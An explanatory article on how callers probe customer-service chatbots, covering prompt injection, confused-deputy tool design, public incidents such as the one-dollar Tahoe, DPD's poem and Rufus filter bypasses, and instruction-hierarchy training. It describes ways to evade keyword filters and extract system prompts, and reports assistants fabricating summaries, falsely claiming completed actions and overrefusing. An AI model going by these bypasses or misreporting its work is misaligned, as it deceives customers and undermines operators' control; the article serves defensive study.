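# Probing customer-service chatbots: unintended answers, summaries of other callers' sessions, and the defences

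## How a customer-service assistant works and where other people's data could enter

A customer-service assistant is software that uses a language model to compose replies to a company's customers, in writing or aloud. A language model is a program that extends a text one small piece, or token, at a time, following patterns in a very large body of writing. Banks, shops, airlines and utilities use these assistants to explain products, look up orders and balances, and in some cases change records, such as by reissuing a card, cancelling a booking or paying a refund. Here, "assistant" means the whole deployed system, including its instructions, tools, stored data and surrounding code, while "model" means only the language model inside it.

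A caller is anyone who can open the chat window or dial the number, whether honest or not. Probing means asking for the same thing in many ways, in one conversation or over several, to find an answer or action the operator did not intend. It can be as harmless as getting a shop's assistant to do someone's homework. More seriously, a caller may try to get a stranger's data, such as a summary of the previous customer's conversation or the transactions on another account. Whether that can work depends on what data the software around the model can access.

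### From login to transcript

Suppose a bank customer writes to ask why a new card has not arrived. The assistant first has to establish who is writing. In the bank's own app, the customer has already logged in, but on an open web page or by email the assistant must ask for identifying details. Shipped Suite's *How does AI verifies customer identity*, a help page for an assistant that serves online shops, describes two checks. Customers who verify the email address or phone number on the account can see their order history, account details and subscriptions, while those who verify a single order can see only that order.

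The software then puts together the context, which is all the text the model can read when it writes its next reply. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, assembles it at every turn. The context includes the operator's standing instructions, or system prompt, which set out the assistant's role, tone and compliance rules. It also includes staff procedures rewritten as ordered steps, templates for common replies, a description of each tool, and a scratchpad of details gathered so far. The model itself keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the software also has to resend the conversation so far, which makes the assistant appear to remember it.

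The system may also search the company's documents and add passages from them to the model's input, a step called retrieval. The simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) has 698 such documents, and tasks draw on 18.6 of them on average.

From this context the model produces either a reply or a tool call, which asks other software to look something up or carry out an action. For the missing card, the tool might query the courier and the bank's order system and return a delivery status. Gupta and colleagues report that an assistant usually has 5 to 15 tools. Their tools return only the fields the model needs, because a raw database response can contain dozens of internal fields that take up space and mislead the model. The software adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a reply for the customer. A guardrail (a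 filter or a second model) may check messages, tool calls or replies. Afterwards the software stores the transcript and a log of the tool calls. It may also store a summary of the session for later contacts or for a human colleague who takes over the case.

Some designs leave less of this to the model. *Beyond IVR* (2026) lays out support flows as fixed steps. Each step lists the requests the assistant may send to other systems, the conditions for sending them and the variables that fill them in. The caller cannot change the order of the steps, but the variables' values still come from the conversation.

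Telephone callers often reach a menu first, which takes key presses, records the calling number and routes the call. The number can serve as a weak identity check, because it identifies a phone line, not the caller. In Google Cloud's retail component, a match on the calling number is the lowest authentication level. After the menu, speech recognition turns the audio into text for the model, or a speech-to-speech model takes the audio directly.

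Both routes add errors that do not occur in a chat window. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, ran 4,200 simulated calls to a utility's billing line through fourteen voice systems. The study's identity check accepted names that sounded alike, because recognisers misspell names, and 1,027 calls passed only because of this allowance. The same check could also reject a caller named "Camila" if the recogniser wrote "Kamila". When a television was playing behind the caller, the share of calls that the systems completed correctly fell from 38.7% to 8.6%. In the records, some systems answered the broadcast, so what a telephone assistant treats as the caller's words may include someone else's.

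### Instructions and messages in one stream

The model receives the system prompt, the history, the retrieved passages, the tool results and the caller's latest message as one sequence of tokens. The software puts markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the markers are tokens too, as Bhattarai and Vu (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, and a caller can imitate them. An operator can strip exact copies of a marker from incoming messages, but stripping every sentence that reads like an instruction is harder.

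Older systems also mistook data for commands, and engineers fixed them by separating the two. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a whistle could pass for a command, until a new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a command, and the fix was to send the command and the text separately. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix is available for language models, because inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only a next token to predict. Bhattarai and Vu argue more formally that if a system tells commands from data by content alone,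 some content will have a non-zero probability of being mistaken for the other kind. They add that this does not mean every deployment will be compromised. Their argument rules out a guarantee of security but leaves open how rare failures can become.

In direct prompt injection, a caller's own message makes the model set aside the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in material the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a profile field. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* gives the example of a database record that contains an instruction to delete everything, which a model with a deletion tool might carry out while summarising the record. In customer service, an attacker could plant a line in a delivery note that takes effect weeks later, in a session with somebody else.

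A caller does not always need either kind of injection to get another customer's data. If the tools will return any account, a plain question and a plausible excuse may be enough.

### Who is asking, and what they may have

Authentication means establishing who the caller is, and authorisation means deciding which records and actions that caller is allowed. An assistant can authenticate a caller correctly and still get authorisation wrong, for instance when a properly logged-in customer asks to see a relative's account. Workato's *Establish user identity*, a software vendor's guide for its own assistants, says a conversation cannot establish that someone who claims to be an administrator is one, or that a user has permission to act for a colleague. The guide's remedy is to use the login to look up the user's role in the company's identity system.

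Many designs nonetheless write the verification rule into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. The test assistant in *The Verifier Tax* (2026) is instructed to make verification its top priority until the customer's identity is confirmed. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant could be talked out of such a rule. They required the assistant in a simulated shop to authenticate customers before any sensitive action, then had a second model try to persuade it not to. The attacks succeeded in 6.7% of attempts against GPT-4o and 46.7% against Qwen2.5-70B, even though the rule was very simple. Both models are old by now, and the rates will have changed.

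A confused deputy is a program that uses its own wide powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. An assistant is one when its tools open the customer database with the assistant's own credentials, which work for every account, although the caller has a right to only one. The tools can instead use the caller's credentials. In its Agent Development Kit documentation, Google leaves this choice to the developer and recommends setting limits inside the tool as well. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that operators should limit the damage a confused one can do.

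### Five places where another caller's data could be

The nearest place other people's data could enter is the model's current context, which normally holds one caller's session. Another person's data gets in only if the software attaches the wrong history or a tool returns more rows than it should. The model can then disclose that data without any further fault, because it can repeat anything in its context.

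A session summary or long-term memory lasts longer. An assistant that stores what it learns about a customer under that customer's identity poses little danger to others, but one that keeps a common store can expose one customer's information to another. Bhattarai and Vu describe a research group whose assistant writes each user's working methods into a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group has been doing, the summary reveals unpublished work, even though no one has attacked the system. A support assistant that noted useful "lessons" from every call could reveal customers' circumstances in the same way. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools), add that planted instructions can spread this way as well as private facts. Google Cloud therefore advises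 developers to isolate memory and state between users.

The retrieval index usually contains help articles and policies, which are the same for everyone. If an operator also loads old support tickets so that the assistant can draw on solved cases, a search can return another customer's ticket unless the software filters by owner.

Most of the data a thief would want, such as balances, addresses and orders, is in the back-end database. The model cannot read the database directly and receives only what a tool call returns, so the data it can reveal from there depends on which records the tool will fetch.

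The transcript store is the last of the five and holds the fullest record of what people said. In an ordinary design the model can't access it, and a leak would come through something that has little to do with language models, such as a stolen staff password. The model gains access if the operator adds a tool that searches past conversations. Gupta and colleagues mask sensitive fields in their logs of tool calls and restrict who can open them, which reduces the harm from either kind of leak.

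### The same two requests in three designs

For example, a customer named Ana is logged in to her bank with account 1001. Ben, who called before her, holds account 2002. Ana asks the assistant for "my recent transactions", and then for "the previous caller's".

In design A, the transaction tool accepts any account number the model supplies. For the first request, the model copies 1001 from the context into the tool call, and Ana gets her list. The second request names nobody, and the context contains no "previous caller", so the model has no number to use. It may decline or ask for one. If Ana has Ben's number and says that he is her husband, the model can put 2002 into the same tool. The tool runs with the assistant's credentials and no code compares 2002 with Ana's login, so only a refusal by the model could prevent the tool from returning Ben's transactions. Even if Ana doesn't know a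 number, the model may invent one. Gaire and colleagues note that an invented parameter can lead to a real breach, and in design A, an invented account number that happens to exist would return a real person's transactions.

Developers can easily create this arrangement by accident. In Shi and colleagues' sample tasks, the model itself enters the customer's user ID into the tool that lists the customer's accounts. This is a test environment and doesn't show how many companies do the same. Microsoft (2024) warned developers early that the model in effect generates the inputs to the systems behind it, and that a user's text can influence those inputs in unintended ways.

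In Design B, the server fills in the account number from the login, and the model supplies only, for example, how many transactions to list. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools*, a guide for a widely used programming library, recommends this for user IDs because letting the model control them "may lead to a security risk". The library's *InjectedToolArg* label removes such inputs from the tool description that the model receives and adds them when the tool runs. Ana's first request works as before. However she words her second request, the tool can return only her own transactions. The model might mislabel them as the previous caller's, which would confuse Ana but would not reveal Ben's data.

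The billing line of Meyer and colleagues is a telephone version of design B. The caller gives an account number, a name and one further detail, such as the postal code. Tool code checks these details, does not reveal which one was wrong, and blocks further attempts after three failures. Every later tool uses the verified account, even if the model supplies a different number.

Design B depends on the identity or permission check that comes before it. Someone who passes as Ben gets Ben's records even if the tool works perfectly. The takeovers of Instagram accounts are an example of this kind of failure. Design B also has to cover every tool. If a transcript search still accepted any customer's name, the bank would be back to design A.

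In design C, the model cannot reach any other caller's data. Before the session begins, the server copies Ana's recent transactions into the context. The model has no tools or shared memory, and its index contains only public help pages. It answers the first request correctly from the context. It has no data to fetch for the second, however the request is phrased or how often it is repeated. This design makes the assistant less useful, because it cannot reissue a card or look up anything the server did not load in advance.

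The model in design C can still answer the second request, but it would have to invent the answer. It produces likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation of a request for a summary is a summary. It might produce one in which the previous caller asked about a late fee and disputed a payment of £42.10. Meyer and colleagues concede that their own gate can keep the model from retrieving an account's details but not from making some up. The prompts in *The Verifier Tax* include an instruction not to guess, but such an instruction cannot guarantee that the model will comply.

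### Disclosure, fabrication and unauthorised action

Ana cannot tell from that summary whether it came from Ben's records. It is a disclosure if the assistant gave her true information about him that she had no right to see, even just that he has an account, and a fabrication if the model made the answer up. One reply can contain both, such as a real name attached to an invented dispute. A screenshot of an assistant appearing to reveal another customer's conversation is therefore weak evidence of disclosure. The evidence is in the operator's logs, which record what the context contained, which tools ran and what they returned. If no other customer's data entered the context, the assistant had none to disclose.

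Fabrication is still a fault, because Ana may believe the story about Ben and repeat it, or act on it if it concerns her own account.

An unauthorised action is a tool call that changes something the caller had no right to change, or that the operator's rules forbid. Saboo and Dong (2026) point out in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that an assistant able to issue refunds or modify a database alters live records as well as generating text. The reply may contain no private data. For example, in design A, with a tool that updates contact details, the assistant might reply only with a confirmation after an update that sends Ben's password resets to Ana's email address. Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the assistant carries out the specific forbidden action the attacker wanted, so failing the customer's task is not enough.

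An assistant can also fabricate actions by reporting that it has done something it has not. In calls simulated by Meyer and colleagues, the caller declared itself satisfied 2,072 times, but a check of the transcript and tool results found that 1,122 of those calls (54.2%) had not met their requirements. The caller heard assurances, such as that a payment was on record, but could not see the tools behind them. Similarly, a prober who is told that a stranger's address has been changed cannot see whether it was, and neither can a journalist who receives the recording from the prober.

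## What callers have made public chatbots say

In several well-known cases, a chatbot's reply caused harm even though no record changed and no customer's data leaked. One assistant swore at a customer and another offered a car for a dollar, and the callers published the exchanges. These reports are easier to check than claims about another customer's account because the harm doesn't depend on any tool call behind the reply, though someone still has to confirm that the assistant produced the words.

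### A car for a dollar and a poem against the company

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville when he noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that he asked it to write a script in Python, choosing a request as unrelated to the dealer's business as possible, and it did. His screenshots spread, and other people joined in. Chris Bakke told the chatbot to agree with everything he said, then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which Fast Company prices at $76,000. According to Futurism, the chatbot replied, "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies." Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The Decoder reports that he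 got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, with extras that included a luxury weekend at a resort.

White simply asked for something the model could do but the operator had not planned for. Bakke's instruction to agree with everything was a direct prompt injection. Fraser claimed an authority that the assistant could not check.

Fullpath, the company that supplied the assistant to several hundred dealers, shut it down on the Watsonville site. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that people had tried for hours, that most attempts had failed, and that the assistant had never disclosed confidential dealership data. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the assistant often refused, but it does not report finding the dollar deal in them. The Autopian tried the dealers' assistants about a day after the first posts, got refusals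 to everything unrelated to cars, and said it could not prove that the screenshots were genuine. They probably were, since Horwitz conceded that anyone who wants silly tricks from a chatbot can get them, and Fullpath had the logs and a strong reason to say so if the posts were forged. The attack success rate is unknown because the viral posts show only successes and nobody published a count of attempts.

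The evidence is better for the parcel company DPD, because DPD confirmed the exchange. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to find a missing parcel. Fortune (2024) reports that the assistant could not connect him to a human, so he asked it for a joke. He then asked it to write a poem about how bad the company was, to swear, and to name better delivery firms. It wrote the poem and swore. HRD's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* also quotes a haiku in which the assistant described DPD as "a useless chatbot that can't help you". DPD told TechInformed that the messages came from its customer service chatbot, which had used AI successfully "for a number of years", and blamed an error after a system update. DPD switched the AI part off at once. The update could have dropped an instruction or a filter, but other faults would also fit DPD's explanation.

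Some assistants have gone wrong without any probing. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) describes how Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began talking about its mother unprompted in February 2026. Woolworths traced this to lines that staff had written to make Olive more personable, and removed them. Odd behaviour in a transcript therefore does not by itself show that somebody attacked the assistant.

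### Why a narrow role leaves the other abilities in place

A model learns to write code, verse and insults from the same general training that teaches it to answer questions about brake lights. Training stores these abilities in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which token it is likely to produce next. A car dealer that deploys the model usually leaves the parameters unchanged and adds a system prompt that describes a role. The prompt changes which replies are likely, but the model can still write a Python script. Whether it does so when a caller asks depends on how strongly the instructions weigh against the request.

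Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says in CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) that a system prompt is "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". That is a little too strong, since the Watsonville assistant refused most of what people tried, according to its vendor. The instructions have an effect, but the operator has to write them for requests that nobody has thought of yet. An instruction to be a helpful agent for a car dealer doesn't obviously forbid writing a poem, and it even gives the model some reason to write one when a customer asks.

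This also explains why an assistant can keep customers' data safe and still embarrass its operator. In design C, for example, Ana can get the assistant to write a sonnet about the bank's fees even though she can't get Ben's transactions.

One way to deal with the cause is to use a model with fewer abilities. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, recommends small language models that cover one subject, such as the ingredients of a food company's products, and run on the company's own machines. She told CIO that this is also the most expensive option. Most operators keep the general model and put filters around it, an approach outsiders have been able to observe at length in Amazon's shopping assistant.

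### Rufus and filters that match words

Amazon launched the chatbot Rufus in 2024 to help customers of its app and website choose products. That July, *Bad Rufus* (Dror and Lanyado, 2024) described tests by the security company Lasso. When testers asked where to buy acid, Rufus refused to answer. When they asked for a T-shirt and acid, it refused to help with the T-shirt but listed shops that sold acid. When they asked for everything needed for a heist, it wrote a refusal but displayed matching products with links underneath.

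The heist reply suggests that the check covered the text but not the product search that ran alongside it. Dror and Lanyado plausibly blame the combination of retrieval and guardrails for this kind of behaviour, although they could only see the assistant from outside. The acid result is odder, because both questions contained "acid" and a plain list of forbidden words would have stopped both. At least one of the two decisions must have depended on something other than a simple word match.

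In September of the same year, Tenable's *Amazon Rufus AI* reported that Rufus would explain how a teenager could buy alcohol and that it had disclosed its system prompt. Dror and Lanyado also say they obtained the prompt, and that Rufus then answered questions it had blocked earlier. A model can invent a system prompt, as it can invent a session summary, and only Amazon could compare the result with the original. Tenable told Amazon about the weakness on 20 August 2024. Amazon replied that it had already found the problem internally, but it had not fixed it when Tenable published, and Tenable found new ways to exploit the assistant even as Amazon updated it. Both security companies sell protection for AI systems and gain from alarming results, though Amazon's acknowledgement makes Tenable's report more credible.

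Fast Company dates the acid and alcohol answers to between late 2025 and early 2026, which is more than a year too late. In that period, people revived the older practice of getting free work out of Rufus. Reddit users concluded in late 2025 that Rufus was a general model behind a simple keyword filter, and claimed that they could argue their way past the filter or tell the model to stop refusing. They also said that the model was Claude, made by Anthropic. Amazon lists Claude Sonnet among the models behind Rufus, along with its own Nova and a custom-built model, but a caller cannot see which of them wrote a given reply.

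A keyword filter compares the characters in a message with a list. It cannot detect what the person wants done, and the same task can be worded in very many ways. If the list contains "Python" and "code", a caller can get past it by describing the program's steps in everyday words, misspelling the terms, switching to another language or spreading the request over several messages. The same list blocks a customer who wants a book about Python. Virgin Money had a similar problem in 2025, when its assistant treated the word "virgin" in a customer's message as offensive, according to CX Foundation. Adding words to the list catches more rephrasings but also blocks more real customers.

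The operator can instead let through only messages that contain shopping terms, but an off-task request then passes if it mentions a product. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* suggests that this may have helped a user who posted a robotics question on 6 March 2026 and received a correct formula. The question mentioned tactile sensors, which Amazon might have taken for a product enquiry. The outlet's own tests only partly supported its headline. Rufus explained the difference between two processor families on the first try, started to answer whether the AI bubble would burst but broke off, and resisted the other attempts.

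A reader commented, reasonably, that comparing processors is what a shopping assistant is for. Amazon itself advertised Rufus for "broad-range and specific shopping questions, and everything in between". No filter can enforce the limits of the role if the operator can't define them. In April 2026, CIO reproduced two clearer examples, getting Rufus to supply a program for the Fibonacci sequence and a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese. A shop that sells groceries might be glad to supply the recipe, but the program is clearly outside the role. Because CIO got the program from Rufus itself and didn't rely on a screenshot, it is the firmest evidence that the assistant still answered off-task that spring. Amazon renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping" on 13 May, so the test doesn't cover later versions.

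### Screenshots from McDonald's and Chipotle

While people were testing Rufus, posts about two restaurant chains drew even more attention. One claimed that a McDonald's assistant called Grimace would debug Python, so people no longer needed to pay for Claude. According to a summary on X, the story had 1.6 million views. Fast Company noticed that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told the outlet that an internal investigation had found no trace of the exploit and that McDonald's believed the images were fraudulent. The source is anonymous and apparently close to the company, so this is not conclusive. Still, if the assistant had been providing code to anyone who asked, so many people saw the claim that there should have been many different screenshots.

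It is unclear whether Pepper, Chipotle's ordering assistant, ever answered a coding question. In March 2026 the head of a company called Docket posted an exchange in which it appeared to do so. CX Foundation reported the exchange as fact and added that Chipotle had since fixed the problem. The same article recommends Docket as one of the firms that sell tests for such assistants, so the poster has an interest in the story. Chipotle then told CIO that somebody had "Photoshopped" the post and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". Chipotle did not answer when CIO asked what Pepper does use and how the company knew the image was fake.

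If Pepper picks from prepared replies, as Chipotle says, it cannot write programs, however a caller phrases the request. But in June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* contradicted Chipotle's denial, reporting that the developer Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with the server behind it, and that Rob Dezendorf used that connection to run a coding tool he named ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle then changed its system so that the connection no longer worked. According to the developers' description, quoted by Downes (2026) in *ChipotlAI-Max*, Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft, and it solved programming exercises.

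The two accounts cannot both be true as they stand. The developers published working software that other people copied, which is stronger evidence than a screenshot, and a company has little reason to close off a connection that yields only burrito orders. But Dezendorf was hoping for a marketing deal with Chipotle, and Gizmodo does not describe running the tool itself. The March screenshot could also be fake even if the June project was real. Chipotle could settle the question with its server logs.

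A screenshot alone is weak evidence, because anyone can edit one, and an authentic one may leave out the earlier message that produced the striking reply. Failure to reproduce the reply does not prove forgery, since operators react within hours and a model may answer the same question differently the next time. The most reliable claims in this section are those that the operator confirmed, as at DPD, or that a third party reproduced on the live system, as with Rufus.

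If people use these assistants for free computing, the operator pays. Kale told CIO that a question about an order takes 200 to 300 tokens and a programming task easily more than 2,000, which he estimated costs about ten times as much. At that ratio, if a hypothetical one in twenty conversations were off-task, they would account for about a third of the bill. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner expects little harm, because most large companies pay a flat price or run their own models. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubts that many people will bother when ChatGPT has a free version. A cap on tokens per answer would limit the cost, but callers can split a task into smaller pieces, and some legitimate questions need long answers.

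Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, told Gizmodo that he saw no hacking in off-task use and compared it to taking too many free samples in a supermarket. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, saw more risk in Dezendorf's published instructions for using other companies' chatbots this way, because they are evidence of intent.

### When a company has to stand by the answer

A false promise can cost an operator more than a stolen script. In the best-known ruling on such a promise, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the customer was not probing the chatbot. Rivers decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims.

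On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the airline does not accept such requests after the journey. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the week and spent months asking for the difference. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

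Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and he called it "a remarkable submission". Press reports often attribute the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline, but it is Rivers's. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

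The ruling rests on negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong with five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, it must have made the statement carelessly, the customer must have reasonably relied on it, and that reliance must have caused a loss. Rivers found all five. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare, so the damages were C$650.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

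The decision carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow. Sookman (2024), a lawyer's commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also made a weak case. It relied on its contract terms without filing them, and it did not explain how the chatbot worked. A company that produces a clear disclaimer might do better. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the decision does not establish that a language model wrote the reply. Rivers's reasoning would still apply to a language model, because it does not depend on how the reply was produced.

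A misrepresentation claim like Moffatt's would help a manipulator much less. Bakke had told the Watsonville assistant to agree with whatever he said, so he could hardly claim to have taken its agreement as the dealer's considered word. He had also lost nothing. Damages for misrepresentation put customers where they would have been without the false statement, and Bakke would still have had his dollar and no Tahoe. To get the car, he would have to show that the exchange formed a contract, an issue Moffatt's claim did not raise. CX Foundation reports that the dealer did not honour the deal, and Business Insider called the deal not legally binding, but neither cites a ruling.

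After *Moffatt*, an operator can't excuse itself by saying that the chatbot spoke for itself, at least before this tribunal. To resist a commitment that a caller obtained by manipulation, the operator would have to point to the caller's conduct, and for that it needs the whole transcript. The final offer in Fraser's case, $17,300, was about 7% below the asking price. That is an ordinary discount, and someone who saw only that offer might well think a buyer could rely on it. The earlier messages make this less plausible, because in them he pretended to be the manager.

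A case is harder to judge when the caller tells no lies but repeats the same refund question until the answer changes. Moffatt won partly because nothing had given him reason to doubt what he read. A caller who has been refused nine times has reason to doubt a tenth answer that grants the refund, and the operator's logs would contain all nine refusals.

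## The case for making the assistant itself resist

Air Canada lost its case because its chatbot misstated the refund policy, and DPD was embarrassed by a poem its chatbot wrote about the company. A permission check on a customer database would have prevented neither, because the harm came from what the chatbots wrote. To catch such a reply before the customer reads it, the model that writes it, a second model or a member of staff has to judge what it says.

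A capable model also handles rephrasing better than a keyword filter does. It can often recognise a request for somebody else's balance however the caller words it, and distinguish it from a customer's question about what "available balance" means.

### Rules that depend on what people said

Many company rules are hard to write as code. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) split the written policy of a simulated airline into 43 requirements. Code can check 14 of them using only the values in a tool call, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier look-up. For example, some depend on whether the assistant offered insurance, why the customer wants to cancel, or whether the customer said yes after seeing the full details.

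The figure of 29 somewhat overstates the argument. The paper labels ten of those requirements as needing only a look-up, such as the customer's membership level, which ordinary code can do. That leaves 19 of 43, or 44%, that depend on what people said.

Kang and colleagues also put the point mathematically. Let p be the probability that a tool call complies with the policy, given the call and everything that came before it. The best possible estimate from a check that uses the whole history is p. A check based only on the call must give the same estimate for every history that leads to that call, and the best choice is the average of p over those histories. Its expected squared error is larger than that of the full-history check by E[Var(p | call)], the average variance of p among histories that end in the same call. Suppose half of all identical booking calls follow a clear yes and half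 follow no answer at all. Then p is either 1 or 0, the call-only check's best estimate is 0.5, and the extra error is 0.25. More computation cannot remove this error, because the call lacks the necessary information. However, an operator can supply some of that information without a model, for instance by adding a "confirm" button and having the software record its use.

Of the large developers, OpenAI comes closest to arguing for this view. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an assistant to a human support worker who can give refunds and gift cards and whom some customers will try to mislead. Training leads ChatGPT to refuse in most of the attacks on it that the company knows of. OpenAI predicts that a "maximally intelligent" model will resist social engineering, which is manipulation through lies and pressure, better than a human worker, but concedes that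 this is not always feasible or affordable. Anthropic reports how often injections succeed against its models, and Google offers a filter called Model Armor. OpenAI also calls for limits outside the model, so it disagrees with the critics mainly about how much the model's own judgement can contribute.

### Teaching a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, an OpenAI paper published four months after the one-dollar Tahoe, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) traced such failures to models that give a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. They proposed ranking the system prompt first, the user's messages second and text returned by tools last. In their example, a bot that sells cars should agree to speak Spanish, because the request fits the job, but should not comply when a customer tells it to forget its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. A question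 about the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids move, doesn't contradict the system prompt but has nothing to do with cars, and they count it among the requests to ignore or refuse. By that standard, the Watsonville assistant should have declined to write White's Python script.

Wallace and colleagues built training examples in two ways. The first, context synthesis, covers compatible instructions. A model writes a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into parts, some of which go into the system prompt and others into the user's message. The training target is the model's reply to the whole request. The second, context ignorance, covers conflicting instructions. A model writes a system prompt containing a rule, such as never to give legal advice, and then a user message meant to get round it. The target is the answer the model would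 have given without that message, or a refusal where no sensible answer would remain.

The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, on these examples. Robustness rose by as much as 63% on one of the tests, and by more than 30% against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training), although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Writing the ranking into the system prompt helped much less. The trained model also refused more of the harmless requests that resemble attacks, and the paper concludes that the models are "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

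OpenAI later added a level, so the ranking is now its own rules, then the operator's instructions, then the caller's, then text from tools. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, defines the rule with sets. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, Cᵢ is the set that the instructions at level i allow, and Bᵢ is the set that remains after level i. Going down the ranking, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not. Suppose Ana's bank forbids any reply about other customers. If she asks for an answer in Spanish, the set shrinks to the replies that satisfy both her and the bank. If she asks for Ben's balance, no reply satisfies both, so the assistant ignores her request.

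The formula does not determine whether a caller's statement is true. Fraser's claim to manage the dealership came in a user message, so a model trained this way should give it only a caller's authority. Ana's claim that Ben is her husband is not an instruction. If the bank lets spouses see each other's accounts, no instructions conflict, and the model must judge whether to believe her.

The ranking also depends on the markers that label each part of the context, and attackers have forged these to make tool output look more privileged. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes forged labels more useful to attackers, because the model has learned to give more influence to text with a high-ranking label. Even when the labels are correct, a trained model can still give a user's request too much weight, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

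Many existing tests also miss an important step for an assistant that changes records, which is the model's decision to call a tool. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, a broad earlier test, supplies the model with ready-made tool calls and results. A good score on IHEval is therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse to call a refund tool when a caller pressed it to.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

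Fixed examples prepare a model for attacks that are already known. In adversarial training, an attacking model generates new ones while the target model learns to resist them. Guo and colleagues gave the target simple rules, such as never to reveal a PIN or always to include a certain word, so that a short program could check whether a reply obeyed. The attacking model, which had no safety training to restrain it, wrote a message, received the result, and revised the message within a fixed number of tries. Training then used the final version and rewarded the target for replies that followed the higher-ranked rule. As the target improved, the attacker had to produce harder messages.

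To test the result, the researchers paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, before and after this training. For each combination of system and task type, successful attackers shared a bounty, usually $510.

| System | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After adversarial training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
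| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

These attackers wrote their own messages and changed them after each failure, as a prober on a company's website would. But the tasks concerned PINs and forbidden words, not customer records. The last row also makes the monitor, a second check on each reply, look better than it is. The researchers counted an attack as failed whenever the monitor flagged the reply, and the success rates do not reflect harmless replies that it might flag by mistake.

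Training of this kind can also make a model refuse too much. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests written to look like forbidden ones, and penalised refusals of them. When they left these requests out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering legitimate requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses the same trade-off by treating violations of the highest-ranked rules as more serious than violations of lower-ranked ones. It reports better handling of conflicts and far fewer needless refusals than the standard form of its training method.

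### Developers' figures and the number of attempts

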